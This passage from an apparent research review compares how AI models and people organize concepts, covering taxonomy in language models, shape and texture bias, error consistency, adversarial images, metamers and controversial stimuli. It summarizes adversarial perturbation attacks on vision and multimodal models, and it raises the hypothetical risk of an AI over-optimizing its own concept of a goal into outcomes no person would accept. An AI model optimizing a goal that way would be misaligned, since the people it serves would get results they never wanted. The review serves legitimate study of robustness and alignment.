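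A rotation allows much less adjustment than the full matrices that made vision models hard to tell apart, so the match is reasonably good evidence of shared structure. The match was weaker for words with several meanings. With one version of the Wikidata vectors, ada-002 scored 81% for words with one meaning and 68% for words with four or more. The researchers later titled the work *Large language models partially converge toward human-like concept organization*, and "partially" is a fair correction. The Wikidata vectors also reflect links of every kind, so a good match doesn't show that a model separates "a dog is an animal" from other connections between "dog" and "animal".

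Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2026), in *The role of System 1 and System 2 semantic memory structure*, tested something closer to that separation. They built three word networks for people and three for each of two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, all starting from the same roughly 12,000 words. In each set, the first network linked words by free association, such as "doctor" and "sick". The second linked each word to the words in its definition. The third linked words by categorical relations, which here included synonyms and antonyms as well as broader and narrower terms.

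The researchers then measured how much structure they would lose by merging networks. Keeping all three networks separate was best for the human data, but for each model, merging its associative and categorical networks lost little structure. They conclude that the models lack some of the taxonomic knowledge that people have. The two networks overlap partly because the models often gave associations when asked for categorical relations. For example, a model asked for the opposite of "chair" might answer "table", although a chair has no opposite.

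The comparison is uneven because the human associations came from thousands of volunteers, while the human definitions and categorical relations came from WordNet, which experts compiled. Ordinary people asked for the opposite of "chair" might also say "table". The models' networks may also depend on how the prompts were worded. The experiment shows that these two models don't reliably separate association from classification in their answers, but it doesn't show that their internal vectors fail to do so.

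### Encoding a taxonomy and using it

People don't use categories only to say what something is. They also use them to guess at facts nobody has told them. Saxe and colleagues included this in their theory. If their network learns that item i has a new property, its prediction for another item j is

prediction = (hᵢ · hⱼ) / |hᵢ|²

where hᵢ and hⱼ are the two items' vectors in the hidden layer. In the earlier example, suppose the network learns that canaries have some new property. Its predictions for the other items depend on which distinctions it has already learned:

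| Distinctions learned so far | Salmon | Oak or rose |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Animal or plant | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| All | 0.37 | 0.14 |

At first the network extends the property to everything, then mainly to animals. Finally, it extends the property much less, even to the salmon. Children's guesses also tend to narrow with age. The hierarchy guides what this network infers about new facts, so the network uses the taxonomy in at least one of the ways people do.

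The evidence for language models is weaker. A linear map can often find an item's parent category, and Sakata's interventions show that the directions sometimes affect the category a model names, but naming the category is the task most closely tied to the taxonomy. Having a WordNet-like tree in its vectors also doesn't mean that a model uses categories as people do. People prefer one level of a hierarchy and treat some members as better examples than others, and neither habit follows from the tree alone.

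A stronger test would shift a model's representation of "dolphin" from mammal towards fish and then ask the model whether dolphins breathe air or feed their young on milk. If these answers changed along with the category, the model would be using its taxonomy to infer other facts. If only the category name changed, the model would be relying on its taxonomy for such inferences much less than people do.

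## Vision models' errors and their use of shape and texture

A network can correctly label a photograph of a cat from the animal's outline, its fur or both. Researchers have tested which cue networks rely on by making images in which the two conflict. They have also checked whether models and people mislabel the same images.

### A cat with elephant skin

The best-known conflict experiment is in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018). It used style transfer, which gives the objects in one picture the surface pattern of another, to make 1,280 images such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and then clicked on one of 16 categories. They were told that no answer was right or wrong. Four convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, classified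 the same images.

Shape bias is the number of answers that match the shape divided by the number that match either the shape or the texture. In a later test, reported in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019), a ResNet-50 named the shape for 11.7% of images and the texture for 48.4%. Its shape bias was 11.7 / (11.7 + 48.4), or 19.5%. The measure excludes the remaining 40% of images, for which the model named neither.

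Geirhos and colleagues found a very large difference between people and networks:

| Who or what classified the images | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |
| ResNet-50 trained on stylized images | 81% |

For the last row, the researchers gave every ImageNet photograph the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer helped to identify the object. A network with the same design as the ordinary ResNet-50, trained on these images, learned to rely mostly on shape.

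They also suggested that the ordinary network preferred texture because a network can do fairly well on ImageNet without using outlines. A modified ResNet-50 that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, which are too small to show an outline, still had the right label among its top five guesses for 70% of ImageNet photographs. On the stylized images, the same kind of network reached only 10%.

### Shape bias in later models

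The low shape-bias figures describe networks from the 2010s. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) tested 52 models and found that vision transformers had a higher shape bias than most standard convolutional networks. Adversarially trained networks, which learn to resist tiny changes designed to mislead them, scored higher than nearly all the other models. But rotating images by 90 degrees cut the adversarially trained networks' accuracy by 50%, so a strong shape bias doesn't guarantee human-like recognition.

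Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, tested vision-language models on the same conflict images. In many of these models, CLIP or a similar network processes the picture and passes the result to a language model, which writes the answer. A large version of CLIP alone had a shape bias of about 60%. The vision-language models' shape bias ranged from 52.9% to 73.8% when they had to choose a category, and most had a similar bias when they wrote a caption. According to the paper, the only models known to reach the human level of shape bias were image generators adapted to classify pictures.

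They also tried to change the bias by having another language model repeatedly rewrite the prompt to push the answers towards shape or texture. For one model, InternVL-Chat 1.1, the shape bias ranged from 49% to 72% with little change in accuracy. This search for prompts used the test images themselves, so it shows only that such prompts exist. Pushing towards texture worked better, because the models mostly favoured shape already.

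People respond to instructions in a similar way. Their shape bias fell from 96% to about 70% when Geirhos's team told them to name the texture and ignore the shape. Even then, they relied on shape about as much as InternVL did with the prompt that most favoured it.

The steering works because CLIP's output contains information about both shape and texture. The language model seems to base its answer almost entirely on one of them. For LLaVA-NeXT 7B, the shape and the texture were the two most probable answers for only 17.7% of images.

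### What the conflict images measure

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) raises three objections to the original experiment. Style transfer copies colours and small pieces of shape along with texture. It also covers the background as well as the object, so the texture category gets more of the image. Finally, people answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have drawn their attention to shape. The icons seem too weak a hint to explain people's shape bias of 96%, but the other two objections affect what the networks' scores mean.

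Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time. They cut photographs into tiles and shuffled them to disrupt shape, smoothed surfaces to reduce texture, and turned pictures grey to remove colour. The table shows how well 20 people and several models kept their original accuracy.

| | 9 tiles shuffled | 36 tiles shuffled | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
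| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| Vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP (transformer) | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The basic ResNet-50 lost far more accuracy when small parts of the images were scrambled than when textures were smoothed. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape (the form of an object's parts) and have no inherent bias towards texture.

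However, the shuffling was a stronger treatment than the smoothing. When the researchers measured both on other photographs, smoothing left about 52% of the texture, while shuffling 36 tiles left only about 18% of the shape. A network that relied equally on both would therefore lose more from the shuffling. The researchers also picked most of the photographs because a ResNet-50 was especially confident about them, and a network may give the same answer on such photographs even after losing some evidence.

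The dispute is also partly about what the word "texture" means. Some of the "textures" in the original experiment were pictures of many bottles or clocks side by side, which contain local shape. Both experiments suggest that a conventionally trained ResNet-50 depends more than people do on small details, whether these are called texture or local shape, but neither supports the claim that networks in general use only texture.

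### Architecture or training?

In the position paper *CNNs Don't See Shape* (2026), Kayyam, of the company BrainChip, argues that the bias comes from the way convolutional networks work, so more data will not remove it. These networks start from small regions of the image and then pool the results, which discards exact positions. Kayyam holds that extra data can change a network's answers while leaving this mechanism intact, so the bias returns on unfamiliar kinds of images.

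Kayyam's evidence is a small experiment with networks trained on striped squares and dotted circles, which could be identified by either shape or pattern. When Kayyam swapped the patterns, the networks classified the images by pattern, not outline. The design builds on work by Nicholas Baker and colleagues, who concluded in 2018 that convolutional networks do not classify objects by their global shape. Like Baker's images, Kayyam's have texture only inside the object, which avoids the problem with backgrounds.

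But the experiment gives little support to the claim about convolution. Kayyam also tested a vision transformer and a simple network with no built-in preference for nearby pixels, and both also did better with texture alone than with shape alone. Something other than convolution must have made texture easier to learn, perhaps the images, which were only 28 pixels wide.

Hermann and colleagues had already found evidence that convolutional networks can learn shape. They used large letters made of small copies of another letter, such as an H built from little S's. AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet needed less data and time to learn the large letter.

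They then looked for the source of the texture bias in ordinary training. Standard training shows a network random crops of each photograph, some as small as 8% of its area, so the network often doesn't see an object's full outline. Changing how the photographs were cropped and altered made a large difference. Each row in the table below keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Training of a ResNet-50 | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
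|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| Distorted colours | 25.8% | 76.9% |
| Blur | 30.7% | 76.8% |
| Added noise | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the picture | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| Alterations applied more often | 55.2% | 72.0% |
| Training for three times as long | 62.2% | 71.1% |

The training objective and the architecture had smaller effects. The main cause is therefore more likely to be training than architecture, although even the last network in the table is far from the human figure. Relying more on shape also lowered that network's accuracy by 5.5 points, which suggests that texture helps distinguish ImageNet's categories, many of which are dog breeds with similar outlines.

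### Measuring whether errors coincide

Shape bias concerns one pair of properties. A more general test asks whether two systems fail on the same images. Two accurate systems will agree on most images by chance, simply because both are usually right, so researchers have to correct for this. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, did so with Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, and called the result error consistency:

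κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two systems agree on an image when both are right or both are wrong. Suppose each is right 90% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, both are right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of images and both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they agree on 82%. If they instead agree on 85%, kappa is (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17. A kappa of 0 means they agree no more than chance would predict, and a kappa of 1 means they fail on exactly the same images.

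On the images with conflicting shape and texture, these were the average scores:

| Pair | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.331 |
| ResNet-50 and a person | 0.068 |
| CORnet-S and a person | 0.066 |
| AlexNet and a person | 0.080 |
| CORnet-S and ResNet-50 | 0.711 |

CORnet-S, a version of the primate-inspired network CORnet, made errors that were no more human-like than those of an ordinary ResNet-50, and the two networks mostly failed on the same images.

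The low scores with people are partly due to arithmetic, because kappa can reach 1 only if both systems are equally accurate. Suppose the shape counts as the right answer, and people name it for 80% of the images and a network for 12%. They can then agree on at most 32% of images, while chance agreement is about 27%. The highest possible kappa is therefore about 0.07, roughly what ResNet-50 scored. A low kappa on these images may mostly reflect the network's known preference for texture. However, Geirhos and colleagues also found a large gap on ordinary ImageNet photographs, where people and networks were about equally accurate, though the human data came from only two people.

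In a much larger comparison in 2021, 90 people completed 85,120 trials on 17 sets of unusual images, including sketches, silhouettes, and photographs with added noise or blur. The best models were more accurate than people on most of the sets, at least when people saw each image for only 200 milliseconds, but their errors still differed from people's. On 12 of the sets, the more accurate models were no closer to people in which images they got wrong.

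On the other five (sketches, silhouettes, edges, conflict images and blurred images), people were more accurate than the models. The more accurate models also made more human-like errors, and models trained on very large collections did best. Higher accuracy alone may explain some of this similarity, because the highest possible kappa rises as a model's accuracy approaches people's. On sketches, however, Geirhos and colleagues found the first models whose errors were more like people's than standard networks' errors were.

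Most models also agreed closely with one another, regardless of their design or whether they had learned from labels. Their similar solutions are doubtful evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis, because people had not arrived at the same solution. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that networks trained on the same photographs exploit the same accidental regularities in them. In support of this, they found that two different networks trained on the same images agreed more about which images were hard than two copies of one network trained on different images.

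### Newer comparisons

Binxia Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, reanalysed most of these data with 31 models. They argue that averaging over mild and severe distortions hides important differences, because people can hardly recognize anything in the most distorted images. They therefore grouped the distortions by how much they reduced human accuracy and left out those that reduced it to chance.

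They also added a measure of whether two systems give the same wrong answer. If a person calls a blurred cat a dog and a model calls it a truck, kappa counts this as agreement because both are wrong, but the second measure doesn't. They averaged the two measures and divided the result by the score for pairs of people.

Vision-language models such as CLIP made consistently human-like errors on both mild and severe distortions. Convolutional networks' errors were more human-like than vision transformers' on mild distortions, but less so on severe ones. For heavy blur and noise, the convolutional networks' kappa with people fell nearly to zero. No model agreed with people nearly as much as people agreed with each other.

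The ranking doesn't show that language itself makes errors more human-like, because the vision-language models had also learned from far larger collections than the convolutional networks and most of the transformers, which had learned only from ImageNet. In 2021 Geirhos and colleagues tried to find out what made CLIP different. A ResNet-50 trained with CLIP's objective did badly on unusual images, and one trained on labels that CLIP had produced did no better than an ordinary ResNet-50. They concluded that CLIP's advantage came from a combination of its architecture and its objective.

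The models in Xu's comparison are also fairly old. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (Murlidaran and Eckstein, 2026) tested nine vision-language models from 2017 to 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3. Each model described 200 images, half of them film scenes with complicated social behaviour. In one of these scenes, a nurse vaccinates a boy who is laughing and yelping. The 2017 model described only "a young boy wearing a baseball hat and a man", while a 2024 model recognized the injection.

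The researchers compared each description with the human description that people had voted the best of 20. On the film scenes, the four older models did worse than even the lowest-ranked human descriptions, and the five newer ones did about as well as the highest-ranked. The newer models rarely missed an important object, misidentified one or invented one. They did about as well on 100 photographs that had never been online, so familiarity with the films doesn't explain the result.

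One remaining difference was that the parts of an image that mattered most to a model were sometimes not those that mattered most to people. Murlidaran and Eckstein tested this by covering a third of each image at a time and measuring how much the descriptions changed. The result is rather uncertain because the comparison for each image used only three covered versions. The researchers counted kinds of error but did not calculate kappa, so their results can't show whether the newest models and people find the same images hard. If a model makes almost no mistakes on ordinary scenes, researchers will need harder or stranger images to find out.

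### When measures of human-likeness move apart

A model can become more human-like by one measure and less so by another. Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Low-Level and Texture Human-CLIP Alignment*, followed an open version of CLIP through 65 rounds of training. After each round, they measured its texture bias on the conflict images and how well it matched people's ratings of image quality. People had rated how badly distortions such as noise or blur damaged a picture, and the researchers checked whether the model's representation changed most for the distortions rated worst.

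CLIP's match with people's ratings of distorted images peaked early in training and then declined. Its texture bias was also strongest early on and then fell, so its use of shape became more human-like while its response to distortions became less so. Over the same period, it became better at naming objects and less sensitive to noise. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues suggest that CLIP first learns fine visual detail and later learns more abstract features that leave out much of it. A model that is less sensitive to noise will recognize a cat in a noisy image more reliably, but it will be worse at predicting how much the noise bothers a person.

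The evidence for this explanation is limited because it comes from one model, and because measures that change steadily during training will correlate whether or not they share a cause. The ratings also concern picture quality, so their decline doesn't mean that CLIP's concepts became less like people's.

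## Images optimized to separate models from people

Two systems can agree on every picture in a large test and still rely on different features. In *Controversial stimuli*, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019) imagine a network that learns to tell pets from wild animals. Owners mostly photograph their pets with phones, and professionals photograph wild animals with better cameras, so the network could get most answers right by detecting the kind of camera. Testing it on new photographs from the same sources would not reveal this.

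Enlarging a random test set is a slow way to find rare disagreements between a model and people. If a model disagrees with people on one image in a million, a random test of 10,000 images has about a 1% chance of including such an image. Researchers therefore also use programs that search for disagreements by gradually adjusting a picture until a model responds to it in a chosen way.

### Small changes that alter a model's answer

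An adversarial example is an image with changes so small that people still see the same object, but a model gives a different answer. A network might label a photograph of an elephant correctly, then label the altered version a clock with high confidence. Researchers usually limit how far each colour value can move, for instance to 4 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. Changes optimized for one network often cause errors in others, even those with quite different designs.

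Adversarial training makes networks more resistant to such changes, but not immune. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports that Swin-L, a leading network trained this way, correctly labels 79.7% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, but only 62.3% after changes of up to 4 steps.

Current multimodal models have the same weakness. In *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026) found that in 38% of cases, changes of at most 4 steps made Qwen3-VL name a false object, confirm that it was there and deny that the real one was. The researchers had full access to the model, so the figure doesn't show how often someone without that access would succeed. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) traces such failures mainly to the part of the model that processes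 images, and finds that larger-scale training alone doesn't prevent them.

### Different images that a model treats as the same

Adversarial examples show that models respond to differences that people ignore, but models also ignore differences that are obvious to people. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested for this in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, borrowing the idea of metamers from the study of colour vision. There, metamers are lights that are physically different but look identical because they produce the same response in the eye.

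To make a metamer for a network, the researchers recorded the activations that a photograph produced at one layer, then adjusted random noise until it produced nearly the same activations there. The later layers then responded to both images in nearly the same way, so the network gave them the same label. If the network discards only information that people also discard, people should be able to recognize the new image too.

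About 20 people per experiment sorted the photographs and metamers into 16 categories. For all ten standard networks in the main tests, people recognized metamers from early layers well but did little better than chance on those from the last layers, many of which looked like noise. Results were similar for networks trained without labels and for networks trained on stylized images to rely more on shape. Adversarial training made the metamers easier to recognize, though they were still harder to recognize than photographs.

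Other networks usually failed to recognize these images too. Across 219 combinations of network and layer, the metamers that people recognized best were generally those that other networks recognized best. This suggests that each network has its own quirks on top of something closer to what people see, rather than that all networks share one non-human concept of a cat. In line with this, *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) reports that metamers matched to several convolutional networks at once can look natural and recognizable. These results give some support to the natural abstraction hypothesis, although any single network still has its own quirks.

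People might have similar quirks, but nobody can check, because making a person's metamers would require detailed access to that person's brain. Feather and colleagues reply that changes in training and design greatly reduced the quirks of some networks, so a recognition system need not have such large ones. They also point out that passing the test proves little, because a program that just copied its input would pass. Its only metamer for a photograph would be the photograph itself.

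### Images on which two models disagree

An adversarial example counts as a mistake only if people still see the original object, which researchers often assume without asking anyone. Golan and colleagues avoided this assumption by setting two models against each other. Their program looks for an image that model A takes for a 7, say, and model B for a 3. In its simplest form, the score it tries to raise is

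controversy = min[P_A(7), P_B(3)]

Here P_A(7) is the probability that model A gives to 7, and P_B(3) is the probability that model B gives to 3. If these are 0.95 and 0.80, the score is 0.80. If P_B(3) is only 0.10, the score falls to 0.10. A high score therefore requires both models to be confident. People then judge the image, and since they can't agree with both models, their answers always count against at least one.

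In the first experiment, 30 people saw 720 such images, made with nine models that recognize handwritten digits, and 100 ordinary images of digits. They rated how likely each image was to contain each digit. A second experiment tested 60 people and seven models that sort small photographs into ten categories. In both experiments, the average of the other participants' ratings predicted a person's ratings better than any model did. The best models learn both what images of each category look like and how to tell the categories apart. On the ordinary images alone, other models predicted the ratings better and would have been judged the most human-like.

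Images optimized to make two conventional classifiers disagree usually looked meaningless to people. Such images test categories less directly, because most classifiers learn to tell a cat from a horse, not to tell either from a meaningless pattern. Reznik and colleagues therefore limited the search to pictures that an image generator could produce. They made 1,008 of these pictures using four adversarially trained classifiers, and 60 Americans chose between the two labels the models had given each one, such as "lion" and "race car".

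The four models matched between 48.6% and 51.3% of the choices, while the majority view of other participants matched at least 85%. Each person had to side with one model or the other, so the four models had to average about 50% however human-like they were. But none did clearly better than its rivals, which a truly human-like model would have done.

Seventeen other robust classifiers that were not used to make the images provide a fairer comparison. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while pairs of participants agreed 81.3% of the time. Chance agreement is 50%, so these models were a little over halfway from chance to the human level. Their categories clearly overlap with people's, but the boundaries differ.

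The method also works for similarity judgments. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) used sets of faces chosen so that the similarity structures of six models were clearly distinct. People then arranged pairs of faces by how different they looked. The researchers compared only the order of the pairs, with no fitting, which avoids the problem Avitan and Golan found with flexible adjustments.

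### How far the same changes affect people

If these changes had no effect at all on people, that would suggest a deep difference between human and machine vision. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, argued that people can often predict which label a machine will give such an image. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, replied that agreement between people and machines was weak and varied a lot between images. Agreement fell to near chance when they controlled for which images and answer options were used. They suspected that people had been making educated guesses from features such as colour.

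Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, used a more careful test and much smaller changes to the images. In one experiment, 389 people looked at two versions of the same picture for as long as they liked. One version had been altered to make networks classify it as, for example, a cat, and the other to make them classify it as a truck. Some people had to choose which of two nearly identical pictures of an omelette looked more like a cat.

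When pixel values changed by at most 2 steps out of 255, people chose the version that the networks favoured 52% of the time, while a network not used to make the changes chose it 85.3% of the time. People's bias was small but reliable, and it grew with larger changes. It can't come from one version looking more damaged, because people's choices from the same pair shifted when the question changed from cats to trucks. Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistical patterns in images. The networks depend on those patterns far more, however.

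Adversarially trained networks can be used to change images in ways that strongly affect how people categorize them. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, showed 119 people pictures for a fifth of a second each and asked them to choose among nine kinds of animal. With the largest changes in the main comparison, people shown images altered using such a network chose a category other than the original about 90% of the time. When the changes were designed to suggest a particular animal, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Changes of the same size made using an ordinary network had very little effect.

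These changes were much larger than Veerabadran's. Spread evenly over the picture, they would move every colour value by about 20 steps. Random noise of that size doesn't stop people from recognizing the object, so the changes made using the network must affect something that matters to human vision. But they typically had to be about twice as large to have the same effect on people as on a similar network.

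Images near a model's boundary between two categories also tend to divide people. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, generated nearly 20,000 such images of digits and collected 116,715 answers from 246 people. People disagreed about more than half of the images. Yet before any training on people's answers, one network's uncertainty about an image correlated at only 0.08 with how much people disagreed about it. The correlation was low partly because nearly all the images were meant to be ambiguous.

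These results are compatible with those of Reznik and colleagues. A robust network can represent a change that makes a picture look more like a dog to people, and still have a different boundary between dogs and lions than people do.

### The multi-resolution classifier

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* bases its main example on a classifier from Fort and Lakshminarayanan's *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024). People see an object from many distances and with constant small eye movements, whereas a standard classifier receives one sharp, still image. This classifier instead receives several copies of each picture at different resolutions, with noise and small shifts. It also combines the predictions of many layers so that a single overconfident layer can't determine the answer.

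On a standard test, the model resisted adversarial changes about as well as the best networks, without any adversarial training. The changes that did mislead it often made sense to people. For instance, the search turned a cloud into a mountain by adding a dark outline and using the white of the cloud as snow. Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed that a model will be robust if the adversarial changes that mislead it typically look meaningful.

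Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, tested this with a stronger search. The paper's first version reported almost no robustness, but it contained a programming error, found by Fort, that allowed changes up to 20 times larger than the limit. The table gives the corrected results for the publicly released version of the classifier on two collections of small photographs, one with 10 categories and one with 100.

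| Photographs | Accuracy without changes | After the standard test | After the stronger search |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89% | 62% | 11% |
| CIFAR-100 | 64% | 48% | 14% |

Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, reported a preliminary figure of over 20% on CIFAR-100 for a more powerful version. He also argued that some of the classifier's remaining "errors" are not errors. When he showed a lecture audience two altered pictures and a short list of labels, most people also took the house for a road and the sea for a mountain. Two pictures and a short list can't show how often this happens. Zhang and colleagues found that some of the changes in their examples looked meaningful and others did not.

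The pictures may also look meaningful partly because of how they were made. Fort and Lakshminarayanan obtained recognizable pictures from ordinary pretrained networks too, by building the pictures from patterns at several resolutions. Feather and colleagues found that requiring smoother images made metamers easier to recognize without any change to the network. A recognizable picture is therefore weak evidence that the network has a human-like concept.

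*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* doesn't mention the re-evaluation. The metamers and controversial images still support its general claim, because they show independently that models and people can agree on ordinary pictures but disagree on optimized ones, and that a model's training and design affect how much they disagree. But the paper's example no longer supports the claim that consistency across resolutions is enough to bring a network's concepts close to human ones.

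### Agreement under optimization pressure

These experiments are evidence against the prediction that models' agreement with people will mostly survive a determined search for disagreements, and also against the view that there was never much real agreement. Robust classifiers still matched people's judgments well above chance on images designed to make such classifiers disagree, and image changes found using these classifiers altered what people saw. But a model's resistance to small changes is not a good measure of how much it still differs from people. Among adversarially trained networks, Feather and colleagues found no significant relation between how robust a network was and how well people recognized its metamers.

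The comparison is also uneven, because a program can search for misleading images by testing a network directly, but for people it has to test a network that imitates human vision. Gaziv and colleagues therefore treat their results as a lower bound on how easily small changes to an image can mislead people.

The danger for alignment by default is that an AI pursuing a goal would run this kind of search itself. If it looked for whatever best fits its own concept of "a happy person", it might find cases that no person would accept. An AI acting in the world has to bring about real situations, which rules out most of the strange images that a search over pixels can reach. But when Reznik and colleagues limited their search to pictures from an image generator, which people classified consistently, a clear gap between models and people remained. These experiments show that agreement with people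 on ordinary cases is not enough to make a concept safe to optimize. None of them tested a moral concept or a system that acts on its concepts, so they don't show how large the gap would be in those cases.

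## Whether larger and more capable models have more human-like concepts

The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts that agreement with people will rise or hold steady as models improve, while Olah's suggestion allows it to fall again once models pass human level. To test this, researchers score dozens of existing models on their agreement with people and check which model properties predict the score. These properties include the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), the training data, the training objective and results on standard ability tests.

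Such a survey doesn't require training new models, but it can only show correlations. Suppose that instruction tuning, which trains a model further on instructions and good responses, raises a score from 0.15 to 0.45, while size has no effect. If developers have tuned six of eight large models but only two of eight small ones, the large models average 0.375 and the small ones 0.225, so size appears to matter. A regression that includes both size and tuning can estimate what each adds when the other is held constant. But it can't correct for factors the researchers have no data on, such as the contents of the training data, which developers often don't publish.

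### Accurate classifiers and human similarity judgments

The main survey of vision models is by Muttenthaler and colleagues. It found that a model's accuracy at labelling ImageNet photographs hardly predicted how often it chose the same odd one out as people on THINGS. The correlation was 0.099, so accuracy explained about 1% of the variation between models. The odd-one-out format doesn't explain this result, because more accurate classifiers did much better on triplets based on the official broad categories of another photo collection. More accurate models were therefore better at distinguishing categories defined by a dataset's designers, but hardly any closer to people's own judgments of similarity.

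Some comparisons held most other factors constant. Versions of ResNet-50 trained with different objectives got clearly different human-alignment scores. Different architectures trained with the same objective got similar scores, although their ImageNet accuracies varied a lot. The number of parameters made no visible difference. The pattern was the same in two smaller datasets, in which people arranged pictures on a screen.

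The training objective also mattered among networks that learn without labels. SimCLR and MoCo-v2 learn to give similar representations to two altered copies of the same photograph and dissimilar representations to different photographs. Three other networks, which learn only from the matching copies, did better on ImageNet than SimCLR and MoCo-v2 but agreed less with people.

Models trained on captioned pictures, or on a private Google collection of about three billion labelled images, generally matched people's answers better than models trained on ImageNet alone. On triplets where people's answers should be very consistent, these models made almost no errors, while the ImageNet models made many. Networks trained on the EcoSet image collection, however, matched people less well than those trained on ImageNet, even though EcoSet was designed to produce more human-like networks.

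Muttenthaler and colleagues doubt that more data would close the remaining gap. After they fitted a matrix to human choices, the models with the broadest training all reached between 60% and 61.5% accuracy, even though the captioned collections ranged from 400 million to 6.6 billion images. The noise ceiling is about 67%. Avitan and Golan showed that fitting makes models more alike, which weakens this evidence because the similar scores may hide real differences. Still, the plateau suggests that all these models lack something that fitting a matrix cannot add.

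The networks' performance also varied widely between concepts, which the average scores don't show. To compare concepts, the researchers took the triplets that VICE predicts correctly and sorted them by the dimension that best explains the human choice. The networks represented food and animals well, but did worse on objects associated with royalty or sport. The ranking of the models also changed with the concept. On one animal dimension, the ImageNet models were clearly the worst and the caption-trained models did well, but on vehicles the caption-trained models were among the worst. The networks generally did worse on dimensions that matter less in people's choices, including sport and royalty. A model can therefore score fairly well overall while missing many of the smaller distinctions people make.

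### Changing only the training objective

Most of the models in that survey came from different developers. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, trained their own, so they could change the objective while keeping the architecture, size and data the same. Their method uses a classifier's label scores to calculate both the probability of each label and how plausible the image is. Suppose a network gives a photograph a score of 3 for "cat" and 1 for "dog". The exponentials of these scores are 20.1 and 2.7, so the probability of "cat" is 20.1/22.8, or 88%. The sum, 22.8, measures the photograph's plausibility. If a patch of noise scores 1 and −1, "cat" still gets 88%, but the sum is only 3.1, so the model assigns the noise about a seventh of the photograph's probability.

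Training then tries to raise a mixture of the two:

(1 − α)·log P(label | image) + α·c·log P(image)

The factor c keeps the influence of the two parts comparable. When α is 0, the network is an ordinary classifier, and when α is 1, it learns only what images look like. The researchers trained networks at 11 values of α and compared them with people on six tests. The tests covered distorted image patches, the glossiness of surfaces, uncertainty about ambiguous photographs, errors on altered photographs, the use of shape or texture, and the parts of an image that people rely on.

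A mixture was the most human-like on every test. The best α was around 0.5 or 0.6 on four of them, 0.3 for the parts of an image and 0.8 for uncertainty. But the purely generative network never learned to use labels, so it was almost certain to score worse on tests that require them. The researchers also counted accuracy as part of human-likeness on several tests. Shape bias measured without accuracy kept rising as α increased, so the middle value probably scored best on that test because accuracy fell at higher values.

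The gloss test shows how comparing finished models can mislead. In 2021, other researchers found that a generative network predicted people's gloss judgments better than a classifier did. They attributed the advantage to generative learning, but the two networks also had different architectures. When Chang Ortega and colleagues held the architecture constant, the pure classifier predicted the judgments better than the pure generative network, and an equal mixture did better than both 2021 networks.

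The experiment supports the finding that objectives matter and, unlike a survey, shows that they cause the differences. It doesn't show which objective gives the most human-like concepts, because none of the six tests measured how similar different kinds of object are. Chang Ortega and colleagues cite earlier work in which image generators did no better than ordinary ImageNet classifiers on odd-one-out tasks.

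### Image generators and ratings of naturalness

Size does seem to help with some other visual judgments. *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (Fukiage, 2026) tested 25 image and video generators on altered pictures. In some, the eyes and mouth of a face were upside down, which looks grotesque in an upright face but is hard to notice when the whole face is inverted. In others, a shadow, a reflection or the direction of the light was wrong. People rated how natural each picture looked.

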